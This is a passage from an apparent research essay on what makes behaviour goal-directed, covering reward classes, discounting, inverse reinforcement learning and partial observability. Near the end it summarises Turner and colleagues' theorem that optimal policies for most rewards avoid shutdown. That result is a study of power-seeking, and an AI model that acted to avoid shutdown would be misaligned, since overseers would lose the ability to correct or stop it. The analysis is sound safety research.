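| Actions only | stay/stay, go/go |
| State-action pairs | all four |
| Whole histories | all four |

If reward depends only on the action, the system should always take the action with the higher reward, because both actions are available in every state. This gives exactly the two policies that state rewards exclude. If reward can depend on the whole history, the method used for the twitching creature also works for every deterministic policy that uses memory.

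Rewards for state-action pairs can express some ordinary goals, such as reaching A unless the penalty for moving is too large. If each step in A gives a reward of 1 and each move carries a penalty below 9, stay/go is optimal. Above 9, the move from B is no longer worth making, and stay/stay is optimal. For go/go to be optimal with the same reward for A, each move must add a reward of more than about 0.47.

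How we describe the states affects whether a goal depends only on them. Suppose we expand the state to include the system's previous location as well as its present one. A reward of 1 whenever the two differ then depends only on the state, and it makes the patrol optimal. This reward may be closer to what the watchman cares about, since a door left unchecked for a while could have been forced. The restriction to states excluded his patrol because the original description left out the previous location.

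### Do capable systems have to have goals?

Allowing utilities over whole histories also weakens an argument about advanced AI. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Violating the conditions can lose someone money. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement, can pay three pennies and end up with the original drink. We might therefore expect a highly capable system to maximise expected utility, and conclude that it will pursue a goal. As Grace explains, a system that very competently pursues goals that differ from ours is a serious risk.

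The conclusion doesn't follow if any utility function is allowed. The twitching creature then maximises expected utility, and so does the person who keeps trading in a circle, if they value the sequence of trades itself. The theorem describes how to pursue preferences consistently, but it doesn't imply that those preferences concern the outcome.

One reply is that training would eliminate such preferences. If developers reward an AI for its results, they will tend to select against systems that waste resources by going round in circles. Markets have a similar effect. Traders who only want the price to show their lucky number soon run out of money, and other traders then set the prices. This is a good reason to expect some systems to pursue outcomes, but it depends on how people train them, which isn't part of the theorem.

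The theorem also has content when we know what a system would choose in different situations. Suppose that each of three environments lets a system choose one of two states to stay in permanently. The first offers A or B, the second B or C, and the third C or A. If the system chooses A in the first, B in the second and C in the third, a utility function over states can fit its choices only by valuing all three states equally. But if the utility can also depend on which option the system turned down, then "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" are different outcomes, and a utility function that isn't constant can fit all three choices.

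### Tasks that no reward can express

A class of rewards can also be too narrow to represent some things that people want. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study which tasks can be expressed by a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of fixed-length sequences of events. For each of these kinds of task, they find examples that no Markov reward function can express.

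One task is to move in the same direction forever in a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable. No Markov reward makes these four policies better than all the others. Abel and colleagues prove their general result with a simpler example that has two states and two actions and translates directly into the two-state world.

Suppose Alice wants Bob to pick a home and return to it if someone moves him away, but doesn't mind which state he picks. The acceptable policies are stay/go and go/stay. If both are optimal, then staying and going are both optimal in each state, so every combination is optimal, including stay/stay and go/go, which Alice wanted to exclude. Each acceptable policy is uniquely optimal for some reward, but no single reward makes exactly these two optimal.

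Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies can have different values as long as each beats every unacceptable one. This helps with some tasks. For instance, Alice can exclude only the patrol by giving a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for going. Stay/stay then scores 10 from either state, stay/go and go/stay score 10 from one state and 9 from the other, and go/go scores 0. If the first three policies had to tie for best, go/go would be optimal as well.

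The looser standard doesn't help with the task of picking a home. Suppose stay/go is the best policy. Changing one action at a time can always turn a worse policy into a best one without losing value at any step. Getting from go/stay to stay/go takes two changes, and the policy in between is either stay/stay or go/go. One of these unacceptable policies must therefore be at least as good as go/stay.

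The problem also arises outside specially constructed examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for worlds with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets in each condition. In nearly all conditions, some sets were impossible to express. The proportion that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less similar to each other, though Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

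The algorithm behind these tests adds up how often a policy takes each action in each state, with less weight for later visits. It then multiplies each total by the corresponding reward and adds the results to get the policy's value. Each requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards. If rewards can be any number, linear programming can efficiently find a solution or show that none exists. If they must come from a short fixed list, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known.

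Abel and colleagues also used the algorithm to design a reward for a small grid containing a goal and a fire, where moves sometimes slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, quickly found one of them when trained on the designed reward. When trained on the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour, because that reward made other policies optimal.

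Richer rewards can express more. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a reward with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the two-state world, for example, Alice could count moves and stays separately and set a minimum for each. Suppose Bob is equally likely to start in either state and gamma is 0.9. The discounted counts are:

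| Policy | Moves | Stays |
|---|---|---|
| stay/go | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| go/stay | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| stay/stay | 0 | 10 |
| go/go | 10 | 0 |

Requiring at least 0.25 for moves and 5 for stays selects exactly the two policies Alice wanted. No weighted sum of the two counts would do this.

Alice could instead use a utility over histories that gives 1 to any run with exactly one move. Stay/go and go/stay would then average 1/2, because each moves once from one starting state and never from the other, while stay/stay and go/go would get 0. This separates the four simple policies correctly. But a more sophisticated Bob would use memory to move once and then stay wherever he arrived, which gets 1 every time and is not what Alice intended.

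### When is a reward enough?

Whether the reward hypothesis is true, and every goal amounts to maximising expected total reward, depends on which preferences we count as goals. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides a utility function over histories if any two gambles are comparable and the preferences don't go round in circles. It also requires that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles doesn't change which is better, and that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. To turn this utility into discounted rewards, we need a further condition:

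u(first step, then the rest) = r(first step) + γ · u(the rest)

The first step contributes a fixed amount, and everything after it keeps its value except for the discount.

Preferences can violate either condition. A parent with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child outright. Expected utility can't represent this if the only outcomes are "the first child gets it" and "the second child gets it", because the value of the coin toss lies between theirs. The watchman's preferences violate the condition about time. After a step at A he prefers to be at B, and after a step at B he prefers to be at A. If a step consists only of a location, its reward can't reverse his preference about what comes next. If a step also includes the move, a reward can represent his preferences, as it could when it was allowed to depend on the action.

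One of the failures that Abel and colleagues describe has a different cause. Suppose Bob always starts at A and Alice wants stay/go but not stay/stay. The two policies differ only at B, which neither reaches, so every Markov reward gives them the same value. A utility over histories can't distinguish them either, because both policies produce the same histories. Alice's preference concerns what Bob would do if he were at B, so she can express it only by sometimes starting him there. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), the preprint of the analysis by Bowling and others, discusses an example of this kind.

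### Restricting what counts as a goal

The simplest response to the triviality problem is to allow fewer utility functions. If rewards depend only on states, half of the simple policies in the two-state world are optimal only for a constant reward. A stricter option is to make utility depend only on the state at some distant deadline, regardless of how the system gets there.

In the two-state world, this constrains very little. If the system's goal is to be at A at step 100, it has to stay if it is at A at step 99 and go if it is at B. Its earlier moves don't matter, because it can reach A from either state with the last move, so a long patrol followed by one correct move is optimal. The rule would constrain behaviour more if some moves were irreversible or A took many steps to reach, since a system could then miss its target by acting wrongly early on.

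These restrictions also exclude goals that people have. Someone keeping a promise cares about what happened earlier, and someone out for a walk may care more about the route than about where it ends. A compromise is to allow utilities over histories but require some regularity. For example, we might require that if a system prefers an hour at A to an hour at B, it also prefers a day at A to a day at B. That would rule out many artificial utility functions without reducing every goal to a final state.

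A definition can also allow every reward but give some more weight than others. The weights might favour rewards with short descriptions, or sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most states. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses sparse rewards to score policies.

### Watching the same system in several environments

Another approach keeps the reward fixed and changes the environment. Amin and Singh let an experimenter choose several environments with the same states and watch a system act optimally in each. They distinguish two reasons why the reward might remain unknown. Some rewards, like the same prices listed in dollars and in cents, lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment, so no experiment can tell them apart, or needs to. Others would lead to different behaviour in an environment that hasn't been tested yet.

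Suppose there are three states, where A is worth 1, C is worth 0 and B is worth an unknown amount x in between. If the system can go anywhere, it goes to A and stays there, which reveals nothing about x. The experimenter can instead offer a choice between staying at B permanently and a gamble that leads permanently to A with probability p and otherwise to C. The system prefers the gamble when p is greater than x. If it takes the gamble at p = 0.5, x is below 0.5 and the next experiment can use 0.25. Each experiment halves the range, so ten experiments determine x to within about a thousandth.

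Amin and Singh show how to recover the reward for each state, up to the choice of zero and unit. They prove that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically when the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities. When only certain environments are available, repeatedly choosing the most informative one comes close to the best possible result. Knowing the reward also allows predictions of behaviour in untested environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the follow-up by Amin, Jiang and Singh, aims to generalise to new tasks.

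A constant reward, however, remains consistent with any behaviour. A system with a constant reward has no reason to prefer one action over another, so it may act exactly as a system with a goal would. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to find the true reward only when it isn't constant. They also assume that the system acts optimally for the same reward in every environment, which is part of what a test of goal-directedness would need to establish.

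Even so, testing a system in several environments can reveal that it follows a fixed rule. The stay/go rule leads to A in the ordinary two-state world and to B when we swap the effects of the two actions. If reward depends only on the state, the first result implies that A is at least as good as B, and the second implies the reverse, so only a constant reward fits both.

The experiment loses this power if rewards can also depend on actions. A reward of 1 for staying at A and for going from B makes stay/go optimal in both environments, and in every other environment with the same states and actions, because following the rule earns the maximum reward at every step wherever the actions lead. Varying the environment therefore addresses the triviality problem only when combined with a limit on what the reward can depend on.

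Alice faces the reverse of this problem when she designs a reward without knowing which environment Bob will be in. Abel and colleagues prove that even if a task can be expressed by some reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. For example, if rewards depend only on states and Alice wants Bob to follow stay/go, she has to reward A in the ordinary two-state world and B in the swapped one.

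Systems that sometimes choose worse actions can reveal more about their rewards than perfectly optimal ones, since the frequencies of their choices show how much better one action is than another. Suppose a system chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and in the two-state world it stays and goes equally often from both states. It might be indifferent to everything. But with gamma at 0.9, the following rewards would produce the same behaviour:

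| State | Reward for staying | Reward for going |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | −0.9 |

Leaving A gives a reward of 1, and returning on the next step gives −0.9, or −0.81 after discounting. The round trip is worth 0.19, the same as staying at A for two steps. Many other rewards also make these two options equal in value.

Swapping the effects of the actions separates the two explanations. An indifferent system would still choose both actions equally often. A system with the rewards in the table could now stay at A and earn 1 every time by choosing "go", so it would choose "go" there much more often than "stay". For systems of this kind, observing behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward for every state-action pair up to an added constant. But if the system just follows a fixed random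 rule, the method will still find a reward, which will be higher for the actions that the rule makes more likely.

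## How does time discounting change which behaviour looks goal-directed?

To judge whether behaviour is optimal for some reward, an observer also has to assume how the system weighs rewards that arrive at different times. In the two-state world this assumption hardly matters, because stay/go is optimal for any gamma above 0 if A gives more reward than B. Discounting matters when a system must choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later.

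### Near and far

Suppose a system can choose "near", which takes it in one step to a state that gives 1 per step forever, or "far", which takes it in two steps to a state that gives 2 per step forever. Nothing else gives any reward. The values are

V(near) = γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

V(far) = 2γ² + 2γ³ + … = 2γ²/(1 − γ)

so far is better only if gamma exceeds 0.5.

| Gamma | Value of near | Value of far | Optimal choice |
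|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.26 | near |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | either |
| 0.9 | 9 | 16.2 | far |

If the system chooses the near option, an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will call the choice a failure, and one who assumes 0.3 will call it optimal. The two observers can agree about everything else, including the reward in each state.

The rewards may also be unknown. If the far state gives x per step instead of 2, far is better when xγ > 1. At γ = 0.3, x must be above about 3.33, so a system that chooses far could be patient, or it could be impatient and value the far state very highly. Similarly, near is optimal at γ = 0.9 if x is below about 1.11.

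This trade-off between patience and reward exists in every finite MDP. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a set of policies is optimal for some reward at one gamma between 0 and 1, then for any other gamma in that range we can construct a reward that makes exactly the same policies optimal. The new reward for each state can be its value under the best policy at the original gamma, minus the new gamma times the value of the best next state. With gamma at 0.9, the far state is worth 20, the state on the way to it 18, the near state 10 and the start 16.2. Rewards of 14, 12, 7 and 10.8 respectively give the same behaviour with gamma at 0.3.

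These new rewards still depend only on the state. Limiting rewards to states excluded two of the four simple policies in the two-state world, but it doesn't let an observer infer gamma. So if the observer allows every possible state reward, the choice of gamma doesn't change which behaviours count as optimal. Gamma matters only if the observer allows fewer rewards, as Orseau and colleagues do with their list of four balloons.

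### What would reveal the discount factor?

Economists have the same problem when they model choices over time, such as whether to replace a car this year. In their models, a person's choices vary partly because of passing tastes that the researcher can't observe, so the data are how often people choose each option in each situation. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, draw on a 2002 result by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. It shows that for every discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, some set of utilities reproduces these frequencies exactly. Researchers therefore often assume a plausible value, such as 0.95. The result also means that no data on choices and situations could contradict the model, just as any behaviour can be explained by some reward.

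Abbring and Daljord consider cases where an option has the same immediate utility in two situations but different consequences later. If people choose differently between the two, they must care about the future. One example is American drug insurance. Patients paid 25 per cent of the cost of further drugs while their total drug costs for the year were between $275 and $2,510, then the full cost until the total reached $5,726. A given drug presumably does a patient as much good at a total of $1,000 as at $2,400. Patients who ignore the future will cut back only after passing $2,510, while those who look ahead may cut back as they approach it.

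Abbring and Daljord prove that this kind of information generally leaves a finite number of possible discount factors, if we exclude values very close to 1. Many researchers had assumed that it leaves only one. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. People may respond the same way because they care a little about a large difference in their prospects or a lot about a small one. At most one value fits if the effects of a choice disappear quickly enough. For instance, if the owner of a machine replaces it next year, it no longer matters whether they also replaced it this year.

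The extra assumption also makes the model testable, because some behaviour will not fit any discount factor. A test of goal-directedness needs this property.

We can apply the same idea to the near and far states. Suppose Amin and Singh's method of offering gambles, with a worthless state as the zero point, shows that the far state is worth twice as much to the system as the near one. If the system still chooses the far state when it takes three steps longer to reach than the near one, but not when it takes four steps longer, then 2γ³ is more than 1 and 2γ⁴ is less than 1, so γ is between about 0.79 and 0.84. This assumes that the journey itself is worth nothing to the system. If the journey had positive value, the system would look more patient than it is.

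### Preferences that reverse

So far, each step of delay has multiplied a reward's weight by the same number. If the weight is instead 1/(1 + delay), a form of hyperbolic discounting, a reward of 1 now beats a reward of 1.5 one step later, which is worth only 0.75. But if both rewards are ten steps further away, the larger one is better, because it is worth 1.5/12, or 0.125, while the smaller one is worth 1/11, or about 0.09.

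No single discount factor γ fits both choices. Preferring 1 now to 1.5 at the next step requires 1 > 1.5γ, so γ < 2/3. Preferring 1.5 after eleven steps to 1 after ten requires 1.5γ¹¹ > γ¹⁰, so γ > 2/3. With exponential discounting, each extra step reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. With hyperbolic discounting, an extra step halves the weight of an immediate reward but reduces the weight of a reward ten steps away by only a twelfth.

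Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives this example. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and a fixed value for money can explain either choice, but not both. The observer might conclude that these people aren't pursuing any goal, although they prefer more money to less and want it sooner rather than later.

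Lattimore and Hutter call discounting time consistent if the plan that is best at one time is still best later, whatever the environment. Let d(k, t) be the weight that a system at time k gives to a reward at time t. They prove that discounting is time consistent exactly when, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for every t from k onward

A system's preferences between plans are guaranteed to stay the same as time passes if and only if the weights of all future rewards grow or shrink by the same factor. This condition is sufficient because multiplying the value of every plan by the same number doesn't change which is best. It is necessary because, if the ratio between the weights of two dates changed, we could choose a reward for each date so that one is better before the change and the other is better after it. In the hyperbolic example, a reward at step 10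 has 12/11 times the weight of a reward at step 11 when the system is at the start, but twice the weight once the system reaches step 10. The preference therefore reverses whenever the later reward is between 12/11 and 2 times as large as the earlier one.

Exponential discounting is the only kind that meets this condition if the weights depend only on the delay, but they can also depend on the date. For example, rewards at times 1, 2, 3 and so on could have weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes this discounting as time consistent, with a horizon that grows as the system ages. A system with these weights prefers near if offered the choice at time 0 and far if offered it at time 1 or later. It never changes a plan, because at time 0 it would already have planned to choose far at time 1. An observer who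 assumes a fixed gamma would still have to conclude that gamma had risen from below 0.5 to above it. Sequences that shrink faster than exponential ones tend to have the opposite effect and make a system more short-sighted as it ages. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), a theoretical study of general reward-maximising agents, extends its results to time-consistent sequences of this faster kind.

The phrase "whatever the environment" matters in the definition because a hyperbolic discounter's inconsistency appears only if the environment class includes conflicts between sooner and later rewards. In the two-state world, a hyperbolic discounter rewarded for being at A will never change its plan, because going to A and staying there gives the highest possible reward at every step.

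### Inferring what someone wants when they give in to temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how an observer can account for hyperbolic discounting instead of treating its effects as random mistakes. In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but the route passes a doughnut shop and she ends up eating there. Another branch of the shop is closer to where she started, so her route is inefficient whichever food she prefers. Temptation would explain her behaviour if she prefers the café from a distance but, once she is near the shop, prefers the doughnuts she can have almost immediately.

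Alice is "naive", meaning that she plans as if her future self will weigh the options as she does now. Beth has similar preferences but is "sophisticated". She knows that she would give in at the shop if she took Alice's route, so she takes a longer one that avoids it.

The same difference appears with rewards of 1 at step 10 and 1.5 at step 11. A naive system plans to wait for the larger reward and then takes the smaller one. A sophisticated system would accept a cut in the larger reward from 1.5 to 1.1 to have the smaller one removed, because at the start 1.1/12 is still slightly more than 1/11. To an observer who assumed exponential discounting with gamma at 0.9, this would look like giving up reward for no benefit.

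The observer in the model considers many possible people. They differ in how much they value each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, how strongly they discount, how random their choices are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or non-discounting. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting at first but less good afterwards. The observer calculates how likely each possible person would be to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each person.

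Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the walker knew all about the restaurants, and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. People then rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. The highest ratings went to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth.
- Another 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's, this time without any information about what the walker knew or liked. The model and the participants had the same three explanations at the top. Both favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences, such as liking one branch of the doughnut shop more, over temptation.
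- A further 50 people saw three trips by the same walker, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants agreed. Without time inconsistency, the model inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the trip to the café as noise.

Temptation did less well in the second experiment partly because it requires the café to be only moderately better than the doughnuts. If the café were much better, Alice would have walked past the doughnut shop, and if it were no better, she wouldn't have set out for it. The final experiment is only weak evidence that most people infer a preference for the café, because the margin of error was 7 percentage points, which makes an even split possible. But it does suggest that many people do more than count visits. All three experiments measure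 agreement with other people's guesses about what the walker wants, and those guesses could be wrong.

Allowing for bias makes more behaviour fit a goal, but it also makes the goal harder to identify. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that when people don't discount exponentially, their behaviour generally gives too little information about their rewards to determine which policy would be best for them.

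### Other ways to count the future

An observer can also do without a single discount factor. The table shows how four alternatives treat near and distant outcomes, with fixed and moving finite horizons in separate rows.

| How rewards count | When far is better than near | Can the system's plans change? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a fixed deadline | more than two steps remain | no |
| Up to a moving horizon | the horizon is more than two steps away | yes |
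| Average reward per step | always | no |
| Bounded total reward | depends on the environment's schedule | no |
| State-dependent discounting | depends on the discount in each state | no |

With a fixed deadline T steps after the choice, the near option earns T and the far option earns 2(T − 1), so the far option is better if T is more than 2. After the deadline, every behaviour is equally good. A system near its deadline and a system with a low gamma may therefore both choose the near option, but for different reasons.

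A moving horizon always stays the same number of steps ahead, which can make a system postpone a reward forever. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, a system can collect a single reward at any time. The reward starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on for as long as the system waits. A system that considers only the present step and the next one will plan to wait for 2/3. At the next step it will plan to wait for 3/4, and so on, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with a discount factor of 0.9 would wait two steps and take 3/4.

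An onlooker would probably conclude that the system with the moving horizon isn't trying to get the reward, even though it always takes the first step of the plan it rates highest. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead and rarely have serious problems of this sort, presumably because most strategic games lack rewards that rise in this way.

Under average reward, far is better than near, because it yields 2 rather than 1 and the longer journey doesn't affect the long-run average. But if the system can also wait, any finite delay before choosing far is optimal too, because waiting doesn't lower the average either. Someone who watches the system for a limited time therefore can't catch it making a mistake unless it does something irreversible, like choosing near.

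Legg and Hutter bound the total reward but leave its timing to each environment, so pursuing near rewards works best in some environments and pursuing distant ones works best in others. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this approach can represent more complicated time preferences than a set of discount weights can, but offers no simple way to adjust how short-sighted the system is. It also can't produce the reversal in the hyperbolic example, because the system gives a reward the same weight whether it is close or distant.

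The last alternative allows the discount to vary with the state and action. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from seven conditions on rational preferences, including those of von Neumann and Morgenstern and a requirement that plans stay consistent. They imply

U(now) = r(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(next)]

where s is the state and a is the action. The discount Γ can be different for each state and action. It can even be more than 1 at times, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less and less.

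A discount that varies by state might be reasonable. Suppose a system has a 50 per cent chance of breaking down after each step in the far state and a 10 per cent chance elsewhere. If we use the chance of surviving as the discount, the far state is worth 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 and the near state is worth 1/(1 − 0.1) = 10. Near is then the better choice, but an observer who uses a discount of 0.9 everywhere would call it a mistake.

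This flexibility doesn't make any new behaviour optimal if the observer can choose the rewards freely. Pitis proves that for any fixed gamma below 1, some choice of rewards for each state and action gives the same best policy with the same value. However, those rewards may rank other policies incorrectly. In Pitis's example, someone walks forever along a low, middle or high path on a cliff, and can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and the routes that involve jumping down also have set values. No rewards with a fixed gamma can match all of these values. With gamma at 0.9, rewards that match the other routes make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. An observer who only checks whether a system is optimal won't notice this error, but it could affect a definition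 that scores imperfect systems.

### Behaviour that is common across rewards

Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most rewards, rather than for one fixed reward, and how this depends on gamma. They show that the value of any policy in a finite MDP is a ratio of two polynomials in gamma, so the values of two policies are either equal at every gamma or equal at only finitely many. As gamma rises from 0 to 1, the optimal behaviour for a given reward can therefore change only finitely many times, and it stays the same when gamma is close enough to either end. In the choice between near and far, it changes once, at gamma = 0.5.

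They also prove a result that holds at every gamma. Roughly, if one action leaves a system with a copy of all the options that another action would leave, plus some extra ones, the first action is optimal for at least as many rewards as the second. For example, suppose that turning left at a fork leads to a dead end, L, and turning right leads to R, where the system can stay or move on to another state, R′, and stay there. If left is best, swapping the rewards of L and R makes right best. But if right is best, the same swap doesn't always make left best, because R′ might have a higher reward than both L and R.

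If the three rewards are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can calculate how often right is best. Per step, left is worth L, while right is worth R plus γ times any improvement from moving on to R′. The average improvement is 1/6, so

P(right is best) = 1/2 + γ/6

This gives 0.55 when gamma is 0.3 and 0.65 when gamma is 0.9. When gamma is 0, only the next state counts, and the two directions are equally likely to be best.

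The assumed gamma therefore also affects how strongly a right turn is evidence that the system has a goal. Suppose an observer starts with even odds between the system turning at random and being optimal for rewards of this kind. Seeing a right turn raises the probability that the system is optimal to about 0.57 if gamma is 0.9, but only to about 0.52 if gamma is 0.3.

For systems that maximise average reward, Turner and colleagues prove that most rewards make it optimal to avoid any particular dead end if there are enough other places to stay. They apply this to shutdown and to the "game over" state in Pac-Man, since a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. The theorem gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas designers usually try to choose a good one. It also applies only to optimal policies in worlds where the system can see the whole state,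 and they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal.

Gamma also affects which states leave a system best placed to pursue a range of goals. Turner and colleagues measure how well placed a state leaves the system by averaging, over many possible reward functions, how much an optimal policy could earn per step after leaving that state. In the two-state world with random rewards like those at the fork, this average is 2/3 for both states at any gamma, because the system can always go to the better state and stay there. If "stay" stopped working at B and always sent the system back to A, the average for A would fall from 2/3 at gamma 0 to 7/12 at gamma 1. A patient system loses more because it could visit B only every other step. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which moving down leads to the state with the higher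 average when gamma is close to 0, but moving up does when gamma is close to 1.

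## What changes when the system cannot see the whole state?

In the calculations so far, a system in the two-state world could always see whether it was at A or B. Suppose again that each step at A gives a reward of 1, each step at B gives nothing, and gamma is 0.9. Always staying isn't optimal for a system that can see, because if it starts at B it earns 0, while moving to A and staying there would earn 9.

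Now suppose the system sees nothing. It knows what "stay" and "go" do, and it believes that it is at A with probability 0.7. Staying keeps this probability at 0.7, going turns it into 0.3, and going again turns it back into 0.7. With nothing to respond to, a deterministic policy is just a list of actions. These are the expected values of three such lists, for this belief and for a belief of 0.3:

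| Actions | Believes A with probability 0.7 | Believes A with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| always stay | 7 | 3 |
| go once, then always stay | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| always go | 5.11 | 4.89 |

When the belief is 0.7, always staying is the only optimal policy, because any other list of actions lowers the chance of being at A to 0.3 for at least one step. If the system is actually at B, an observer who assumes it can see will call staying a mistake, while an observer who assumes it is blind will call staying the best available policy and attribute the result to bad luck.

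The system can't receive the reward as an input here, because the first reward would reveal where the system was. So the reward has to be a score that only the observer uses.

Even when a system cannot see which state it is in, a goal does not explain every behaviour. If A and B have different rewards, always going is optimal only if the system thinks the two states are equally likely, and then every other policy is optimal too. But always staying now has two explanations. The system may want to be at A and think it is probably there, or the same may be true of B. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, note that we can't infer preferences from choices without knowing the beliefs behind them, or beliefs without knowing the preferences. People seem to readily explain choices by beliefs as well as preferences, as when participants in Evans and colleagues'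 experiments attributed Alice's trip to the doughnut shop to false beliefs.

### Policies without memory

Acting optimally in an MDP never requires memory or random choices. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows that this fails when a system can't tell some states apart. Its main example has two states that look identical. We can call them A and B again, but the actions are now "to A" and "to B", which take the system to the named state. The reward is 1 if the system moves and −1 if it was already in that state.

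A system that can see its state always chooses the other one and earns 1 at every step. A deterministic policy without sight or memory has to choose the same action every time, so it moves once at most and then loses 1 at every later step. Tossing a coin averages 0 per step. With gamma at 0.9, the values are:

| Policy | Needs | First action moves it | First action doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the same action | nothing | −8 | −10 |
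| toss a coin | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| alternate | memory of the last action | 10 | 8 |
| choose the other state | sight | 10 | 10 |

The coin does better than even the luckiest deterministic memoryless policy whenever gamma is above 0.5. If the two starting states are equally likely, an even coin is the best memoryless policy for any gamma above 0, because a system that chooses "to A" with probability p moves with probability 2p(1 − p) at each step after the first, and this is largest when p is 1/2.

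The even coin is uniquely optimal here because we compare it only with other policies that have no memory. Among all possible policies, a random policy is never the only optimal one. A test of optimality therefore has to specify which policies the system could have used instead. An observer will consider coin-tossing optimal if they assume the system has no memory, but poor if they assume it can remember its last action. The difference in reward between coin-tossing and the best policy with memory can be arbitrarily large, because Singh and colleagues allow the rewards to be R and −R for any R.

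In an MDP, one policy is best from every starting state, but when an agent can't see the whole state and has no memory, there may be no such policy. Suppose two corridors lead to junctions that look the same. The exit is on the left for a walker who came along the east corridor and on the right for one who came along the west corridor. A walker with no memory can't tell the junctions apart, so turning left more often improves its results from the east and worsens them from the west. No memoryless policy is therefore best from both corridors. Singh and colleagues use a similar example to show that we can't define optimality for memoryless policies as doing best from every starting state.

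### Paying for information

The tiger problem, described in the introduction to the software package *pomdp*, is a standard example of hidden information. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides treasure, with both arrangements equally likely. The system can open a door or listen. In the version in Sutton and Barto's lecture slides, *Partial Observability*, listening indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. Suppose that the reward is −1 for listening, 10 for finding the treasure and −100 for meeting the tiger.

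If the system could see through the doors, it would take the treasure immediately, and listening first would waste 1. If it can't, the value of opening the right-hand door depends on the probability b that the tiger is on the left:

10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100

At even odds this is −45. After one report of a tiger on the left, b is 0.85 and opening the right-hand door is worth −6.5. After two such reports, Bayes' rule gives

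b = 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97

and opening is worth about 6.7. If the two reports disagree, they cancel out and the system is back at even odds. So a system that listens several times before opening a door may be behaving optimally, although an observer who assumed that it could see would conclude that it was wasting money or enjoyed listening.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), gives the general principle that a system should gather information only when doing so adds more value than the reward it gives up. How much it should gather also depends on what happens after it opens a door. If there is only one game and no discounting, the best policy is to listen until one side is ahead by three reports. The expected total reward is then about 5.2, compared with 4.0 for stopping at a lead of two. But if the game restarts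 after each opening, with the tiger in a new random position, and gamma is 0.9, a lead of two is enough, because listening again would also delay all the later games.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a way to turn any POMDP into an MDP. The system's belief replaces the state, and the reward for an action is its average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief. If the system starts with accurate probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule, this average is its true expected reward, not a reward merely for believing that it is somewhere good, though Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that it can look that way. An optimal policy can then be a deterministic function of the belief. A system needs to randomize only when its memory is too limited to keep track of that belief.

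### Attributing beliefs to a machine

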